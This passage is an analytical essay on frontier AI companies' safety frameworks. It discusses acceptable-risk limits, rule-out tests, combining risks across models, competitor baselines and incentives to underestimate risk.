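Small differences between companies' scores deserve little weight. xAI got 0% for combining scenarios with probabilities although, like OpenAI, it had put figures on severe harm (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage). The researchers also found that no company had set a measurable limit for its safeguards against misuse, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's rule that a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third. The main finding, that none of the 12 frameworks states an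 acceptable probability of severe harm, does not depend on fine judgements, and anyone can check it by searching the documents.

SaferAI's scores for halting development are already out of date for Anthropic. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. It had earlier removed a promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, according to Collman, Rogero and Brewer's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Four of the five companies in the table have replaced the versions that SaferAI scored. Only OpenAI's was still in use when the company judged Astra.

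The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that vague commitments may suit a company that is still learning how to manage a new kind of risk. That is a good reason for an internal document to be vague, but legislators now use these frameworks to hold companies to account. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Because a framework without figures is difficult to violate, the fine gives companies another reason to stay vague.

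A company might also say that the science is not ready. Ziosi and colleagues partly support this. They sort the open problems of AI risk management by cause, and attribute the difficulty of building complete risk models to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. But they attribute the problems in setting or applying criteria for acceptable risk to other causes. Some arise because AI developers depart from established risk management, and others because developers apply agreed methods inconsistently. On this view, a company could decide how much risk to accept without waiting for the better science that would help it estimate its risk.

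### When no new model passes the rule-out test

A rule-out test is useful while some models pass and others fail. Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold, and OpenAI still treated Astra as High in biology more than a year after it first took that precaution. If developers can almost never rule out a capability in a new model, they learn very little from failing to do so.

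Suppose that 20% of new models have a dangerous capability and that the test flags all of them. If it also flags 10% of the harmless models, a flagged model has a 71% chance of being dangerous:

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

If the test starts to flag 90% of the harmless models, because they now do well on the same tasks, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous is only 22%. The developer's estimate before running the test was 20%, so it has learned almost nothing.

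This is not much of a problem for ordinary safeguards. If every leading model requires the same misuse classifiers, those classifiers become standard, and a few harmless models carry protection they didn't need. The rule-out test has still worked as intended. But a rule that halts every new model puts pressure on the company to abandon it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it did not directly replace its old AI R&D-4 threshold.

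A developer needs harder tests or a stated confidence level to keep a rule-out test useful for deciding when to halt. Collman and colleagues suggest that when Google writes that it "cannot rule out" something, its standard for ruling it out may be a specific confidence level rather than zero chance, and that Google could easily clarify which it means.

The test can also miss a dangerous model. Collman and colleagues insert missing words into companies' frameworks to show how easily companies overlook this. For instance, where Google described safeguards for models "reaching" a critical level, they would write "assessed as reaching" it. Under the original wording, a reader could forget that a model may reach the level without Google noticing.

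The EU Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for missed dangers, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave a margin out. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, proposes making developers' financial obligations depend on how accurately they classify their models, which would encourage more careful testing. But if the penalty applied only to missed dangers, companies would be safest flagging every model as dangerous, and the flags would become even less informative.

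### Risks that pass one at a time

Companies accept or reject risks mostly one by one. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks often leave out how to combine several risks into a judgement about the whole model, or leave it implicit. Suppose that each of six companies offers three models, and that each model could cause a catastrophe in four separate ways, each with a 0.1% chance per year. A limit of 0.2% on each scenario would let all of them pass. If the 72 risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

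1 − 0.999⁷² ≈ 7% per year.

The true total could be much lower. If the six companies' models are close substitutes, an attacker needs only one of them, so adding up the companies' risks would count the same attack six times.

The total could also be higher, because attackers can combine models. Kasirzadeh warned in 2024 that several models, each below a threshold, might together exceed it. In a hypothetical two-step attack, one company's capable model completes the first step 90% of the time but the second only 5% of the time, because it almost always refuses to help with that step. Another company's weaker model, which has poor safeguards, completes the first step 10% of the time and the second 80% of the time. An attacker has a 4.5% chance of success using only the capable model and an 8% chance using only the weaker one. Using the capable model for the first step and the weaker one for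 the second raises the chance to 72%, which neither company would find by testing only its own model.

Google looks for the smallest set of abilities that each harm requires, but this also leaves out some routes to harm within a single model. Collman and colleagues object that there may be several such sets. They think practical knowledge of biology, the ability to learn any skill, and skill at long-term planning could each be enough to make an engineered pathogen possible. A developer that watches for only one of these could miss the others.

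Companies have two reasonable excuses for not adding up the risks. The first is that some harms have no common unit. Ziosi and colleagues mention discrimination and the erosion of trust, which are hard to add to deaths from a biological attack. They also note a convention in other fields that lets an organisation accept one risk if it reduces another by at least as much, but it is unclear how to apply this to such different harms. However, the scenarios that matter most in these frameworks involve deaths or financial damage, and a company could total each separately, as American rocket regulators do.

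The second excuse is that no company knows enough about its competitors' models. This is a good reason for a company not to estimate the industry's total, but it doesn't justify leaving out the total across its own scenarios and models. Somebody else has to estimate the industry's total. The EU's AI Office is better placed to do so than any company because it receives reports from many providers, but it has so few staff that it would struggle to test combinations of models.

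### When competitors set the baseline

Several companies judge a model partly by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already make possible. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Google added a similar comparison in version 3.0 of its framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The current version of Anthropic's policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

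Each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose that six companies each release two models a year, and that each new model may create up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model available. After 12 releases, the riskiest model could be 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as risky as at the start of the year, yet every company could truthfully say that none of its models had added more than 10%. Ziosi and colleagues call this pattern a "boiling frog" dynamic. They add that companies also compare their models with human performance, their own previous models or an earlier state of the world, so two claims of small added risk may not be comparable.

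European transport regulators avoid this drift by requiring that a new system bring no more risk than the best existing one. Because they allow no increase, repeated comparisons cannot push the risk up. The same rule would give much less protection if AI companies compared themselves with their least careful competitor.

Comparing with competitors makes sense for a single decision. If an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm, and the company that withholds it loses customers to a less careful one. The Frontier Model Forum has made a similar point about fixed thresholds. This reasoning holds only if competitors would do the same whatever the company decided, which is doubtful in an industry of a few firms that watch one another closely. It also doesn't guide the leading company, whose release sets the baseline for everyone else.

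A fixed date would stop the baseline from moving. OpenAI compares harms with what was possible using the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's 2025 policy compared help with weapons against the online resources of 2023. Both companies used these dates to decide which capabilities were dangerous, but Anthropic's clause about competitors still let it weaken the safeguards required for those capabilities. The clause's one good feature was that it would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate it. A company that relies on its competitors' behaviour could at least publish the total risk next to its own share, as Anthropic now does in words in its Risk Reports.

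### Reasons to estimate low

If companies did state a limit, they would have a reason to produce estimates below it, and they could do so without an outright lie. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe and an honest estimate, the product of three uncertain quantities, is 2.5%. An analyst who sets each quantity 30% lower gets 2.5% × 0.7³, or just under 0.9%, and the model passes. When experts disagree as widely as they did about the number of attackers in the cyber models, nobody could show that a 30% difference was dishonest.

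The same pressure can affect where the limit is set. Kasirzadeh notes that nobody has given a rigorous reason for setting the limit for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, and that a company could argue for the higher figure to put its model in a lower risk class.

Anthropic's present policy largely avoids this incentive because a high estimate does not block a release. However, outsiders have to trust the company to act on what it finds, and Mowshowitz calls trust the central principle of version 3. He thinks the most important parts of the policy are the regular reports, the safety roadmap and the points at which executives, the board or the Trust can veto a large advance in capabilities. The value of a veto depends on the people who hold it, and they too have no figure to compare the risk with.

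Other industries separate the people who estimate a risk from those who set the limit. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the US aviation regulator, rather than aircraft makers, sets the acceptable rate of catastrophic accidents. Under this arrangement, a company would still have a reason to underestimate the risk, but it could not change the limit, and the regulator could ask someone else to repeat the estimate.

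Outsiders could also check a company's forecasts of events that happen often. If a developer predicts five successful attacks on its safeguards in the next three months and 15 occur, readers have a reason to distrust its figures for catastrophes. This would be weak evidence of how well the developer estimates rare events, but outsiders have no such evidence while companies describe risks only in words.

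### Publishing a guess

Collman and colleagues argue that a framework that gives no number for acceptable risk still implies one. A company that prepares for a list of dangers and then goes ahead is acting as though the combined risk from everything missing from the list is acceptable. Their example is highly persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of its commitments in March 2025 because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. They would have accepted an argument that the risk was below some stated percentage, but not understanding a danger doesn't show that it is small.

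They want companies to publish five things:

- the total risk they expect to create
- how reliable their safeguards are
- how they balance false alarms against missed dangers in testing
- the residual risk they will accept
- how they arrived at each number

The numbers may be guesses that companies would revise as they learn more. The essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its authors think disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. They expect honest estimates to show that the companies should stop. The SaferAI scores support their point about the missing numbers, which readers can accept without sharing that view.

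The essay covers frameworks from December 2023 to March 2025, and companies have since partly followed its recommendations. Anthropic now rates the risk from its models in words, and xAI has promised to estimate probabilities. None of the five companies has published how much residual risk it will accept.

One objection is that reliable estimates could take years, and waiting for them would delay safeguards that companies can add today. That delay would be a serious problem. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards without knowing how likely an attack was, and it would have been wrong to wait for a risk model first. But the objection applies only to a rule that nobody may act until the estimates are reliable. Collman and colleagues ask for guesses, which take much less time. A company could add safeguards as soon as it has a plausible scenario and publish its estimate before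 it releases the model.

A more serious worry is that people will treat a guess as a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare very different risks. A company can reduce this danger by publishing a wide range and the reasons for it. A range of 0.1% to 10% would show critics what they are disagreeing with, though it would not settle whether to pause. When OpenAI announced that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from Astra, an outside expert who thought the risk was 1% a year could not tell whether OpenAI believed it was lower or had decided that 1% was acceptable.
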